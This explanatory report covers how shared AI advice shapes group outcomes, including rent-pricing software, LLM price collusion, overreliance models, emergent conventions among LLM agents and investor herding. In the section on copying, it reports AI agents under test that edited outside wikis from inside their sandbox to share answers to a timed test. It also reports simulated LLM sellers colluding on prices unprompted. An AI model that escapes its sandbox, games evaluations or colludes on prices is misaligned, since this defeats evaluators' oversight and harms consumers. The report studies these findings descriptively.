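Suppose competing landlords use the same pricing software. If it tries a 1% rent increase in one building, that building loses 3.3% of demand, which correctly shows that renters are sensitive to price. If it tries the same increase in every competing building at once, each loses only 1.3%. Software that treats each result as a test of one building will underestimate how sensitive renters are and recommend higher rents to every landlord. This can happen even if the landlords don't know each other's rents and the programmers didn't intend it.

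Some economists doubt that a software company would want this outcome. Joseph Harrington has argued that the company should recommend competitive rents, because landlords might not sign up for software that makes them charge too much. But Calder-Wang and Kim suggest that coordinated rents might help a company keep customers, since the software would become more profitable for each landlord as others joined.

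A follow-up study, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026), tries to separate coordination from shared information. Landlords who know more about the market may charge different rents even when each acts alone. The study uses a version of correlated equilibrium to work out which costs could justify the observed rents under any pattern of shared information. If those costs are implausible, self-interest in a single round of pricing can't explain the rents. Landlords would then need another reason to keep rents high, such as the threat that rivals will retaliate against anyone who undercuts them.

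### The case against RealPage

The US Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and announced a settlement in November 2025. Under the settlement, the software may no longer use competitors' private data to calculate rents, and RealPage may train its models only on private data at least 12 months old. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' rents, and accept a monitor. A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

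The government is also pursuing landlords. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on Willow Bridge, which manages over 240,000 flats, alleges that landlords understood the software's likely effect and, by adopting it, agreed to align their rents. On this theory, each landlord's contract with RealPage can form part of an unlawful agreement even if the landlords never talk to each other. The proposed settlement, which contains no admission of liability, would bar Willow Bridge from agreeing with a competing management company to use a particular pricing product.

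Renters brought their own lawsuits, and a federal court approved settlements on 15 October 2026 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The 41 landlords and management companies involved deny wrongdoing, and the court has not ruled on the allegations. Renters' claims against RealPage itself continue (IBTimes UK, *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?*). So do claims by several states, and 25 states support an appeal against the renters' settlements (Perlman, 2026, *States Back AGs' 6th Circ. Bid To Keep RealPage Rent Claims*).

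The difference between an adviser and an agent has mattered in court. American law condemns ordinary price-fixing regardless of any benefits. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) explains that a court in the RealPage litigation instead chose a test that weighs benefits against harms, partly because the landlords had not communicated directly with one another or fully handed their decisions over to the algorithm. But if managers accept nine recommendations in ten, their freedom to refuse makes little difference to the rents most tenants pay.

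The federal settlement restricts the data RealPage can use, but competing landlords can still take advice from the same software. If the main cause was the sharing of current private data, the restrictions should help. If it was an error in how the software learned about demand, like the one in the experiment above, they may not help, because older data could contain the same error.

### Petrol stations and language models

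The German petrol stations mentioned earlier, whose pricing algorithms are AI agents, allow a simpler comparison. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) had no list of stations that used the algorithms, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in pricing. According to Calder-Wang and Kim's summary, prices rose after adoption in markets with two competing stations but not where a station had no competitor.

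A station without competitors can also benefit from tracking demand, so better tracking alone doesn't easily explain why prices rose only where there was a rival. But owners chose whether to adopt the algorithms, so the stations could still have differed in other ways. An abrupt change in prices also can't show whether two stations got their algorithms from the same supplier, so the algorithms may have learned to avoid undercutting each other instead of following a shared plan.

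Researchers have produced similar behaviour in simulated markets, at first with simple learning algorithms and more recently with language models. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had AI agents set prices in markets with few sellers. The agents charged more than the competitive price without being told to collude, and small changes in the wording of their prompts affected how much more they charged. Ballestero and colleagues found that language models are also better than people at matching each other's choices when matching is rewarded.

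Simulated agents have advantages that real sellers lack, such as a fixed set of rivals. Economists including Kühn and Tadelis have argued that practical obstacles may prevent algorithms from colluding in real markets. Shopkeepers who ask a chatbot what to charge can also ignore the answer, and one shop undercutting the rest may be enough to lower prices.

### Bargaining through AI representatives

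The hopeful case for AI coordination starts from an argument by the economist Ronald Coase. When one person's activity bothers another, the two can often find a deal that leaves both better off, if bargaining doesn't take too much time, effort or money. AI representatives could make bargaining much easier by talking to many people at once, learning what each would accept and looking for terms that suit them all.

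Suppose a bar plays loud music until midnight on a street with 200 households. Each household would pay £5 a month for the music to stop at 11, which adds up to £1,000 a month. The bar earns £600 a month from the last hour, so any monthly payment between £600 and £1,000 would benefit both sides. Without AI, the deal probably never happens, because nobody will spend an evening negotiating over £5. If every household had an AI representative that could negotiate in seconds, that obstacle would disappear.

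Representatives could also help people who would act together if they knew that others were ready. If 60 tenants in a building would each sign a complaint as long as 50 did, they may all stay silent because none of them knows that the others are willing. A trusted adviser could tell them that enough people were willing, and none would then have a reason to back out. The same mechanism might help landlords keep rents high.

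Easy communication doesn't remove every obstacle. A household might tell its representative to claim that it doesn't mind the music, hoping for a quiet street at its neighbours' expense. If more than 80 of the 200 households do this, the others' £5 payments no longer cover the bar's £600. A pledge that takes effect only if enough households sign would protect people from paying for nothing, but households would still be tempted to let others sign.

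The available experiments test much simpler bargaining. *Artificial Social Intelligence*, by Tennenholtz and Madmon, describes GLEE, a project in which AI agents negotiate, bargain and try to persuade each other in two-player games. In the trading games, a result is efficient if the item is sold when the buyer values it more than the seller does, and not sold otherwise. It is fairer the closer the price is to the midpoint between their values. Efficiency and fairness both depended on which models represented the buyer and the seller. No model was best against every opponent, and giving both sides the same model did not always produce the best outcome. Human players either outperformed all the models or did significantly worse, depending on their role and the situation.

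These results give some reason to doubt that a single shared representative would be best for everyone. They also mean that a person's share of a deal could depend on which AI system represents them. However, Ballestero and colleagues cite a bargaining study by Imas and colleagues (2025) that found no sign that outcomes became more alike when people bargained through AI. The GLEE games also have only two players, so they leave out the main difficulty on the noisy street, which is getting hundreds of people to contribute to something they can enjoy even if they don't.

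A deal that all its parties sign can still harm people who were never asked. If the bar closes an hour earlier, its night staff lose an hour's pay. The households and the bar together gain £400 a month, however they divide it. If the staff lose more than that, the agreement does more harm than good, even though every representative has served its own client well.

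## How do researchers model a population of advised people, and how far can the models be trusted?

To find out what shared advice does to a large population, researchers study a simplified one, because they can't run the same city twice, with and without a chatbot, and compare the traffic. They usually do this in one of five ways.

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
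| Game-theoretic model | Whether anyone would gain by choosing differently | Whether people would ever reach that outcome |
| Mean-field model (equations in which each person responds to the population average) | Where a very large population settles, and when it tips | The effects of luck in small groups, or of who knows whom |
| Agent-based model (many simulated people following written rules) | What the rules lead to when people differ and learn | Whether real people follow those rules |
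| Simulation populated by language models | What many copies of a model do together, even in open-ended situations | Whether people would do the same |
| Laboratory group of people and AI | What people actually do, and what causes it | What millions of people would do over several years |

In the game with two identical roads, for example, the even split is an equilibrium in game theory, but researchers had to run the game to learn that people came close to it and that GPT agents given a warning did not.

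Evolutionary game theory assumes that people drift towards strategies that have earned higher payoffs, whereas standard game theory assumes that they work out their best choice. If a share *x* of people use some strategy, that share grows at a rate of *x* × (the strategy's payoff − the average payoff). *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews models of this kind that add AI agents to a human population. In some of them, a small fraction of agents that always cooperate is enough to keep people cooperating, although this depends on how strongly people respond to payoffs. These models typically treat the AI agents as independent of each other, so they are a poor fit for shared advice, which has collective effects largely because the answers are connected.

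Laboratory experiments have the advantage of studying real people. Han and colleagues cite one in which a few bots that acted at random helped people on a network to coordinate, though the bots were very simple AI agents and nobody took advice from them. Other experiments do include AI advisers, such as the one in which 480 groups judged news items. But a group of 11 people judging 40 items is very different from a profession that has used the same chatbot for five years.

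### People who stop checking

An agent-based model can cover those five years, but it uses simulated people instead of real ones. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulates 400 people who have access to an AI adviser for 100 tasks in a row. A person can solve each task alone, accept the AI's answer or check the answer first.

1. The person estimates what each option is worth, given the difficulty of the task, their own skill and their current trust in the AI. Checking catches some errors but takes effort.
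2. They choose, favouring the option that looks best. The chance of choosing an option is proportional to e^(*k* × its estimated value), where *k* measures how decisive people are. At *k* = 10, an option worth 0.1 more than another is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen.
3. They see a result and adjust their trust. Someone who checked learns how good the answer was. Someone who didn't gets a weaker and rosier impression, since a wrong answer can pass for a right one.

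Biswas scores overreliance by counting 1 for each wrong answer that someone accepts unchecked, ½ for each partly right one and 0 for everything else, then averaging over all tasks. The score stays above zero even among sensible people. If an AI is right 80% of the time, partly right 10% and wrong 10%, someone who never checks scores 0.15, even when checking wouldn't be worth the effort.

Biswas looks most closely at a setting where the tasks are hard and the AI is poor. There, letting people learn from each other's experiences made their levels of trust more alike but left overreliance between 0.30 and 0.31, whether the network was random or had a few very well-connected members. Averaging brings people's trust levels closer together without changing the mean, so two colleagues with trust levels of 0.4 and 0.8 might both end up at 0.6.

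Connections mattered more when people shared their opinions rather than their experiences. In that case, making the best-connected people distrustful at the start lowered overreliance from about 0.30 to 0.27.

A much larger change came from letting people see how many of their contacts had just used the AI without checking its answer, and assuming that this made doing the same more attractive. Overreliance rose to about 0.51 and the share of tasks in which people checked the answer fell from 29% to 0.4%, even though the AI was no worse and the people were no less skilled.

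### When a population tips

Biswas analyses this collapse with a mean-field model that has only two options, using the AI unchecked and being careful. Let *u* be the share of people who don't check, *s* the strength of social influence and *c* the advantage of care when nobody else's behaviour counts. Seeing others skip the check adds *su* to the appeal of skipping it, so skipping beats care by *su* − *c*. The choice rule turns that difference into a probability, using the logistic function, logistic(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). The population is at rest when the probability of skipping equals the share already doing so:

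*u* = logistic(*k*(*su* − *c*)).

To see when this has more than one solution, rearrange it to give the value of *c* that would hold the population at each *u*:

*c* = *su* − (1/*k*) ln(*u*/(1 − *u*)).

If the right-hand side always falls as *u* rises, each value of *c* matches exactly one *u*, and the population has a single resting point. Two stable states require a stretch where it rises. Its slope is

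*s* − 1/(*k* *u*(1 − *u*)).

Since *u*(1 − *u*) is at most ¼, the slope is at most *s* − 4/*k*. It can be positive only if *ks*, the product of people's decisiveness and the influence others have on them, is greater than 4.

Even then, two stable states exist only if *c* falls within a certain range. With *k* = 10 and *s* = 0.6, *ks* is 6, so the slope is zero where *u*(1 − *u*) = 1/6, at *u* = 0.21 and *u* = 0.79. Putting those values into the formula for *c* gives the limits of the range, about 0.26 and 0.34.

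| Advantage of care (*c*) | Share who end up not checking |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98% |
| 0.3 | 7% or 93%, depending on where they start |
| 0.4 | 2% |

At *c* = 0.3, a population that starts with 40% not checking moves to 35%, then 29%, and eventually to 7%. One that starts with 60% not checking moves to 65%, then 71%, and eventually to 93%, even though the people and the AI are identical in both cases. A small increase in the advantage of care won't rescue the second population, because the state in which most people don't check disappears only when *c* passes 0.34.

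The full simulation showed no such lock-in. Biswas started some populations with low trust and others with high trust, and they reached the same outcome at every level of social influence, even at *k* = 30, where *ks* reaches 18. Biswas attributes this to the lack of a single *c*, because the simulated people differ in skill and trust, the tasks differ in difficulty, and trust keeps changing. Some people tip early and others late, so the total changes smoothly. Random variation among 400 people blurs the change further.

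The published figures also suggest that this population was not near the range where lock-in can occur. Overreliance is 0.52 when almost nobody checks, so a score of 0.30 without social influence means that people were already accepting unchecked answers on more than half of tasks. In the simple equation, that corresponds to a *c* of about zero. Lock-in can occur when *c* is between 0.26 and 0.34, which describes people who would skip the check only 3% to 7% of the time without social influence. At *k* = 30 the range widens to between 0.13 and 0.47, which still excludes zero. If lock-in happens anywhere, it seems likelier in a careful profession than in a population that already skips the check on more than half of tasks.

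None of the model's numbers come from data on real users. Biswas confirmed that it reproduces some known patterns, for instance that people who check a poor AI end up trusting it less than people who don't (0.497 against 0.534). That makes the mechanism plausible, but the model's figure of 0.51 is not a forecast for any workplace.

### Conventions among AI agents

In some simulations, language models decide what each agent does, in place of written rules. The clearest example is a naming game that Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran with 24 copies of one model in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. The models made their own choices and did not advise any people.

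On each turn, two randomly paired agents picked a letter from the same list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its own last five turns, but nothing in its prompt referred to a wider group. Everyone played about twice per round. With three of the four models tested, the whole group still settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round. Llama 2 took longer.

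Some letters won far more often than others, although all ten were equally good. This happened even with models that had shown no measurable preference in their first choice. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues cut the list to two letters, Q and M, and recorded what Llama 3.1 did after every possible short history.

The agents first chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from even. After a match they nearly always repeated their letter, and after a mismatch they nearly always switched. A bias toward M appeared on the third turn. Agents that had failed with M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while agents that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. No test of the first choice could have revealed this bias. It gave M a small lead, which grew on later turns because agents repeat what has just worked.

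Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the rival letter. In comparable experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% could overturn a convention. Among the AI agents, the share needed ranged from 2% with Llama 3 to 67% with Llama 2, and it depended on which letter the group was already using. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter even when no such agents were added. A researcher who used one of these models as a stand-in for people would reach very different conclusions depending on the version. Ashery and colleagues did not use them that way, and they warn that anyone who does should take extra care because of these differences.

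### From 24 agents to 10,000

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) extended the game to much larger groups. An agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five turns has only 1,365 possible memories, including an empty one. The researchers recorded how likely a model was to choose each word with each memory, and could then simulate thousands of agents without querying the model again. They did this for four models and 11 pairs of words, most of them socially loaded, such as "her" and "his".

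After interacting, some groups strengthened a preference that individual agents already had, some developed one that the individuals lacked, and some settled on the word that individuals had disfavoured. With two of the models, groups converged on "her", and with the other two they converged on "his", although individual agents from all four models had started with nearly identical preferences.

Group size also mattered. When copies of GPT-4o had to agree on either "White" or "African", they favoured "African", and larger groups settled on it more reliably.

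| Agents in the group | Runs in which the favoured word won |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A few lucky early matches can lead a small group to settle on either word. Luck averages out in a large group, so even a slight advantage for one word decides the result. Above some critical size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size was two agents for one combination of model and words, and about 10,000 for another.

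A mean-field model explains why the outcome becomes certain. Let *x*ₖ be the share of agents with memory *k*, and let *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) be the chance that an agent with memory *i* moves to memory *k* after meeting one with memory *j*. Then

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*).

The first term counts agents leaving memory *k*, since every meeting changes what an agent remembers, and the sum counts agents arriving at it. The equation has no randomness, so the same starting point always gives the same result. Above the critical size, the simulations matched the equation. The equations also accounted for the exceptions. Large Llama groups often failed to agree on "less" or "more", and in the model neither consensus is stable for them.

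This close match depends on conditions that human populations don't meet. All the agents are copies of one model, any agent can meet any other, and the researchers know exactly how each agent responds to every history. Flint and colleagues mention the first two as limitations.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, offer a way to measure how far a simple equation strays from the population it describes. Their AI agents each start with an estimate of some number and revise it after hearing from others. The simple rule is that an agent gives a weight of at most *λ* to the others and the rest to its own first estimate. Suppose an agent's actual answer never differs from the rule's answer by more than *δ* in a single round. The gap is then at most *δ* after one round and *δ* + *λδ* after two, because each agent passes on part of the others' earlier gaps. Over many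 rounds it can't exceed

*δ*/(1 − *λ*).

If agents give others a weight of 0.25, the gap stays below 1.33 times *δ*, but at a weight of 0.9 it could reach ten times *δ*. A population whose members give heavy weight to other people's opinions is therefore much harder to describe with a simple rule, even when the rule fits each individual equally well.

In the simple model, Liu and colleagues prove that if nearly all the agents' attention goes to the same two sources, the group's average is no more accurate than the average of eight independent estimates, however many agents there are. Correlated errors limit the accuracy of a crowd of people in the same kind of way.

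### Copying outside the laboratory

In May and June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing found that they could edit a few small German wikis from inside their sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. They used the wikis to pass each other questions and answers from a timed test. Each agent ran for an hour or two and kept no memory afterwards. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) analysed the edit history, which shows what the agents wrote and what was on the page beforehand. They focused on 1,201 usernames that had written on pages about test questions.

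Newcomers appeared to copy what they saw in proportion to how common it was. A page that took up a fifth of the wiki's list of recent edits had about a one-in-five chance of being the next page an agent edited. If 20% of recent usernames contained "Scout", so did about 20% of new ones. When the usual wording on the page an agent was editing differed from that in recent edits elsewhere, the agent followed the page 72% of the time.

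Agents copied the conventions of the page they were looking at, so each page was fairly consistent, but the wiki's pages differed from one another. This copying also made the population easy to steer. Agents that saw only "#4" as the label for the fourth question almost never wrote the alternative, "R4", so whoever wrote first could set the convention.

De Marzo and colleagues built a simple model for each kind of choice. In the page model, an agent creates a new page 26% of the time, as the real agents did, and otherwise picks at random from the last 100 edits. The model predicts that 8.4% of pages will attract at least ten usernames, and 9.7% did. This is a fair test because the researchers took the 26% from the record and adjusted nothing to fit the result. The username model produces 252 distinct name parts, compared with 256 in the record, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers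 chose the model's one setting partly to match that number.

Agents that arrived together often had the same test question, so they may have chosen a busy page because they needed it rather than because they were copying others. That explanation works less well for labels such as "#4", which an agent would be unlikely to come up with alone. The log also shows only which text was available to the agents, not whether they read it.

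Similar copying models describe how parents choose baby names, so people may follow the same rule in some settings. But none of these agents could remember the previous day, while a human group usually includes members who remember an earlier convention and can object to a new one.

### How much depends on the prompt

Two teams could study the same question with the same model and get opposite results because they wrote the prompts differently. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

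Researchers had each AI agent play ten rounds of a game against a copy of itself. The prompt described the agent as a strategic player who wanted the highest score. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time when that description was a plain paragraph, but 23.0% of the time when it was a bulleted list with the same meaning.

Other models reacted differently to the format. The largest gap between any two formats was 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7 for a DeepSeek model. Rewording the rules of the game changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by up to 19 points, and presenting its memory differently changed it by 6. Researchers can't tell in advance which of these choices will affect the results.

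Interaction usually made the effect of prompt format larger. Switching the prompt from a paragraph to a list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against opponents with a fixed strategy, and by 75 against a copy of itself. The larger change is consistent with each defection provoking another. For the DeepSeek model, however, playing against a copy reduced the effect. Testing a prompt on a single agent therefore doesn't reliably show how much it will distort a group's behavior.

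Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, argue that how much a simulation is checked should depend on the claim it is used to support. If it is used only to suggest a hypothesis, researchers need to show that the result isn't a fluke of one prompt or model. If it is used to explain why something happens, the result should also hold under changes to the agents' memory, their way of interacting and their surroundings. Simulations used to recommend a policy should meet the strictest standard.

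*Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025) illustrates the gap between a policy claim and the evidence for it. The researchers simulated a small state with 17 AI agents, including citizens, legislators and a prime minister. Adding a constitutional charter and an AI mediator cut a score for power-seeking from 1.85 to 0.45. However, a program calculated the score by scanning speeches and bills for certain kinds of language, and the charter instructed the agents to put public welfare first, so some of the improvement might be a change of vocabulary. The researchers acknowledge that the score is a proxy and that they ran each set-up only a few times. They did not compare the agents with human legislators.

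Passing every robustness check still wouldn't make a simulation realistic. The GPT agents' traffic jam was perfectly repeatable, but it never appeared among people.

### Comparing simulated people with real ones

Researchers often validate a simulated person by checking whether it behaves like the average real one, but a model that passes this check can still get collective outcomes wrong. Suppose 50 real drivers each follow a traffic tip half the time, deciding separately. Their trips on the two identical roads take 60.8 minutes on average. If 50 simulated drivers also follow the tip half the time, but all on the same days, they all use the same road each day and their trips take 100 minutes.

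Copies of one model are prone to this error because they vary too little. Personas helped only partly in Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, and they may also be systematically wrong. *SocioVerse2* (2026), a framework for simulating large populations, warns that language models can over-represent Western, English-speaking views and under-represent groups that rarely appear in their training data.

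One way to check a model is to compare its answers with those of the people it is supposed to represent. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists studies that have done so. In one, Wang, Morgenstern and a colleague recruited 3,200 participants across 16 identities to test whether a model told to answer as a member of a group sounded more like actual members or like outsiders imagining them. A model could easily fail that test and still seem plausible to a reader outside the group.

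Researchers nevertheless often judge simulations by how plausible they seem. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) describes a "validation crisis" in which many studies ask human raters whether simulated behaviour seems believable, or compare only overall statistics. It proposes a harder test, in which a model must predict what a particular user wrote in reply to a particular post.

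The reasons models give for their choices are also weak evidence. In Flint and colleagues' game, the prompt asked for the word before the explanation, so the explanation can't have influenced the choice. Changing what an agent sees is more informative. GPT agents left the jammed road when researchers replaced the warning, which is better evidence that the warning had kept them there than what they wrote about avoiding other drivers.

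Some recent work has better safeguards. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026), a study of polarisation on a simulated social network, gives its AI agents varied personalities and includes one condition that matches statistics from a real population. It also stops a run if too many calls to the model fail, because counting failed calls as decisions to do nothing could produce results that look complete but record no choices the agents made.

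When a simulation fits poorly, the cause may be badly chosen settings or something missing from its design. *Model Capacity Frontier* (2026) suggests measuring the best fit the design can achieve across all reasonable settings before changing it.

Large simulations are attractive mainly because they can run the same population with and without some change, such as a new policy. Past data can't fully validate that comparison, because no historical record contains both versions. *SocioVerse2* can make such comparisons with 19,235 simulated people, using about 275,000 calls to a language model for 15 steps. The paper cautions that the difference between the two runs holds only under the simulation's own assumptions, and that claims about real effects need outside evidence.

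For advised people, that evidence would have to include how they respond to each other as well as to the AI. Biswas proposes an experiment that varies whether colleagues can see if others check the AI's answers. The experiment would estimate *s* from actual behaviour. Together with measurements of *k* and *c*, that estimate would indicate whether a workplace is near the range in which it could lock in.

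## Do AI advisers make investors herd?

Financial markets provide some of the evidence that simulations lack, because exchanges record every trade and chatbots sometimes go down without warning. Financial authorities worry that similar models will give similar advice, leading many people to buy or sell at the same time and push prices too far.

Hansen and Lee (2026), economists in the US Federal Reserve System, list the main official warnings in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, warned of model monoculture in 2024, and the Bank of England of market concentration in 2025. The International Monetary Fund reported in 2024 that herding was among the most frequently cited risks of using generative AI in capital markets.

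Suppose 10,000 investors each toss a coin to decide whether to buy or sell one share in a company. The typical gap between purchases and sales is about 100 shares (the square root of 10,000). If 1,000 of them follow the same chatbot's advice instead, the gap grows to about 1,000. The correlation between two randomly chosen investors' choices is still only about 0.01, but the price responds to the gap, which is now ten times as large.

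A large gap isn't always harmful. If the chatbot's advice correctly identifies an undervalued company, a rush of buyers moves the price closer to the company's value. The buying does harm when it pushes the price past that value, and the price should later fall back.

The warnings cover both chatbots that advise savers and AI agents that trade for funds, and evidence about one may not apply to the other.

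### A trading game for language models

Hansen and Lee repeated a 2009 experiment by Cipriani and Guarino, replacing the financial professionals with AI agents built on four models from 2025 or earlier. In the game, an asset is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, so its price starts at 50. Each trader sees the price, the earlier trades and a private signal that is right 70% of the time (white for 100, blue for 0). Traders then say whether they would buy, sell or do nothing after each colour.

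Asking about both colours shows whether the signal affects the choice. Hansen and Lee call a trader rational if they would buy on white and sell on blue. A trader who would make the same trade on either colour is in a cascade. The trade counts as herding if it matches the majority of earlier trades and as contrarian if it goes against them.

In the first version of the game, herding is never profitable. A trader who sees two purchases and then gets a blue signal has the same evidence as the third news reader in the earlier example, so the asset is worth 70 to her on average. But the two purchases have raised the price to 84.5, so she should sell. Unlike the third reader's judgment, her sale also reveals her own evidence to everyone else.

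In the second version, there is only a 15% chance that an event changes the asset's value. Otherwise the value stays at 50 and the trades are noise. Traders who get a signal know that an event has happened, but the market maker, who sets the price, does not. The price therefore moves too slowly, and a trader can sometimes profit by following the crowd.

| Choice | Professionals, version 1 | AI, version 1 | Professionals, version 2 | AI, version 2 |
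|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal on both colours (rational) | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Follow it on one colour, do nothing on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Herd | 4.9% | 0% | 6.2% | 0% |
| Contrarian | 8.9% | 9.4% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Same trade on both colours, no majority to follow | 5.2% | 0% | 3.4% | 0% |
| Do nothing on either colour | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Trade against the signal | 3.4% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

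The models never herded, but the professionals rarely did either. Much of the difference between them came from professionals who chose not to trade.

The models' near-perfect score in the second version is also less impressive than it looks, because herding was the most profitable choice in 37% of their decisions and they missed it every time. In one session, four purchases and one sale had raised the price only to 62. Given those trades, the asset was worth 83 on average, even after a blue signal. Claude 3.7 ignored the trades, valued the asset at 30 and chose to sell.

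When Hansen and Lee prompted the models to make optimal decisions, herding rose from zero to 47% of decisions, and the average expected payoff rose from 3.80 to 14.95. The higher payoff gives sellers of trading software a reason to prefer this prompt.

The experiment doesn't test what happens when many investors share one model's signal, because every agent received its own. Suppose an asset is worth 100 and 1,000 traders follow signals that are right 70% of the time. If the signals are independent, about 700 traders buy and 300 sell, so the trades reveal the asset's value. If all the traders get their signal from one chatbot, there is a 70% chance that they all buy and a 30% chance that they all sell. Either way, they would all count as rational in the table, because they followed their signal.

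Another variation suggests how a quirk in one model could expose a million users to the same errors. When green meant good news and red meant bad news, the models followed the signal on both colours 98.5% of the time. With the meanings swapped, they did so only 50.8% of the time, and 25% of their decisions were plain errors.

AI agents have looked less rational in other trading games. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), they expected price trends to continue and showed the disposition effect, selling winners too early and holding on to losers. Hansen and Lee's agents knew exactly how reliable their signals were, which real investors never do. In an earlier presentation, Hansen and Lee (2025) warned that AI and people trading together could make markets behave in new and unpredictable ways.

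### Funds that trade with AI

Outside the laboratory, Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026), in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, found that the returns of AI-driven hedge funds moved together less than those of other hedge funds. According to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing*, the average correlation between two AI-driven funds was 0.021, compared with 0.124 between two other funds in the same strategy category. By the formula for effective opinions, a very large group of AI-driven funds would diversify an investor's risk about as well as 48 independent funds, and a very large group of the other funds about as well as eight.

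The record of these AI-driven hedge funds shows that AI trading can be varied, but it is weak evidence about what would happen if thousands of firms used the same language model. AI-driven investing has been growing since the early 2010s, long before ChatGPT, and hedge funds are paid to find what their rivals have missed. AI-driven funds also made up only about 2.7% of the sample in 2023.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, report a simulation in which institutional portfolios became 42% more alike between 2013 and 2024. They fitted their model to real filings, but the result doesn't establish that institutions' actual holdings became more alike.

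### What advised households buy

Private investors often start with shares in too few companies, so advice to diversify could help them a great deal. Baldinger (November 2026) linked investors' prompts and trades on a US platform with the AI's answers. Adopting the AI raised investment in index funds, which hold small stakes in many companies, by 7.6 percentage points relative to single stocks. It also cut the return that people lost through poor diversification by 0.43 percentage points. These results are for people who received advice and could ignore it.

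*AI Financial Advice* provides similar evidence, though from simulated outcomes. The researchers asked a representative sample of people to write prompts about saving and investing, gave the prompts to GPT-5.2, and calculated the lifetime effects of following its answers. More people would hold diversified share funds, and people would hold fewer shares as they aged and keep larger savings buffers. The calculation assumes that everyone follows the advice, but only a minority of young investors in the FCA's survey thought it was fine to rely on AI alone.

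If everyone moves into index funds, portfolios become both safer and more alike. Suppose the return on every share is the market's return plus a shock that affects only that company. The standard deviation (a measure of how far a return typically differs from its average) is 15% a year for the market's return and 30% for each company's shock. A single share then has a standard deviation of √(15² + 30²), or 33.5%. The last column treats a very large number of households as one investor and assumes that "different" shares are spread evenly over the market.

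| What each household holds | Risk to one household | Correlation between two households | Risk to all households together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different single share | 33.5% | 0.2 | 15% |
| Half a different share, half an index fund | 21.2% | 0.5 | 15% |
| An index fund | 15% | 1 | 15% |
| The same single share | 33.5% | 1 | 33.5% |

Moving from the first row to the third cuts each household's risk by more than half and makes their portfolios identical, but the risk to all households together doesn't change. The company shocks already cancelled out across the population, and the index fund makes them cancel within each portfolio too. Similar portfolios are therefore not evidence of greater collective risk. The portfolios in the last row are just as similar as those in the third, but the risk to all households together is more than twice as high.

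The questions people ask may affect which of those rows AI advice leads to. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that models often recommended Vanguard or Fidelity index funds even when users had not asked for a specific product. De Silva, one of the researchers, thinks these recommendations are reasonable but sees a possible conflict of interest, because developers may have an incentive to steer people towards certain products. If many households choose the same fund company, that matters much less than if they choose the same share, since broad funds from different companies hold many of the same shares.

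Asking an AI adviser to pick individual shares is riskier. According to a summary of *AI managed household portfolios*, AI recommendations mainly followed media attention and favoured large technology companies whose prices had recently risen. They did not beat the market after adjusting for risk. If many people acted on such picks, they would be buying the same shares after a rise, which is how prices tend to start overshooting.

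A shared adviser doesn't give everyone identical advice, though. In *AI Financial Advice*, recommendations varied with gender, financial literacy and experience with AI. About two-thirds of the gender gap in the recommended share of equities came from differences in the prompts men and women wrote, and the rest came from the gender label itself. This variation might reduce crowding, but women have little reason to welcome advice that differs only because of the label.

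Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, and Even-Tov and colleagues (2025) studied Italian investors during the ban. According to the summary of their results in Xiaoxue He's *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (2026), the investments people held became more correlated with each other and their portfolios became more volatile, but their risk-adjusted performance did not change. This suggests that people diversified better when they had the chatbot, which fits Baldinger's finding.

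The ban also moved share prices. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that Italian companies more exposed to the technology lost about 9% relative to less exposed ones. The drop reflects what investors thought the ban would do to those companies, so it is little evidence of whether chatbot users trade alike.

### What happens when ChatGPT goes down

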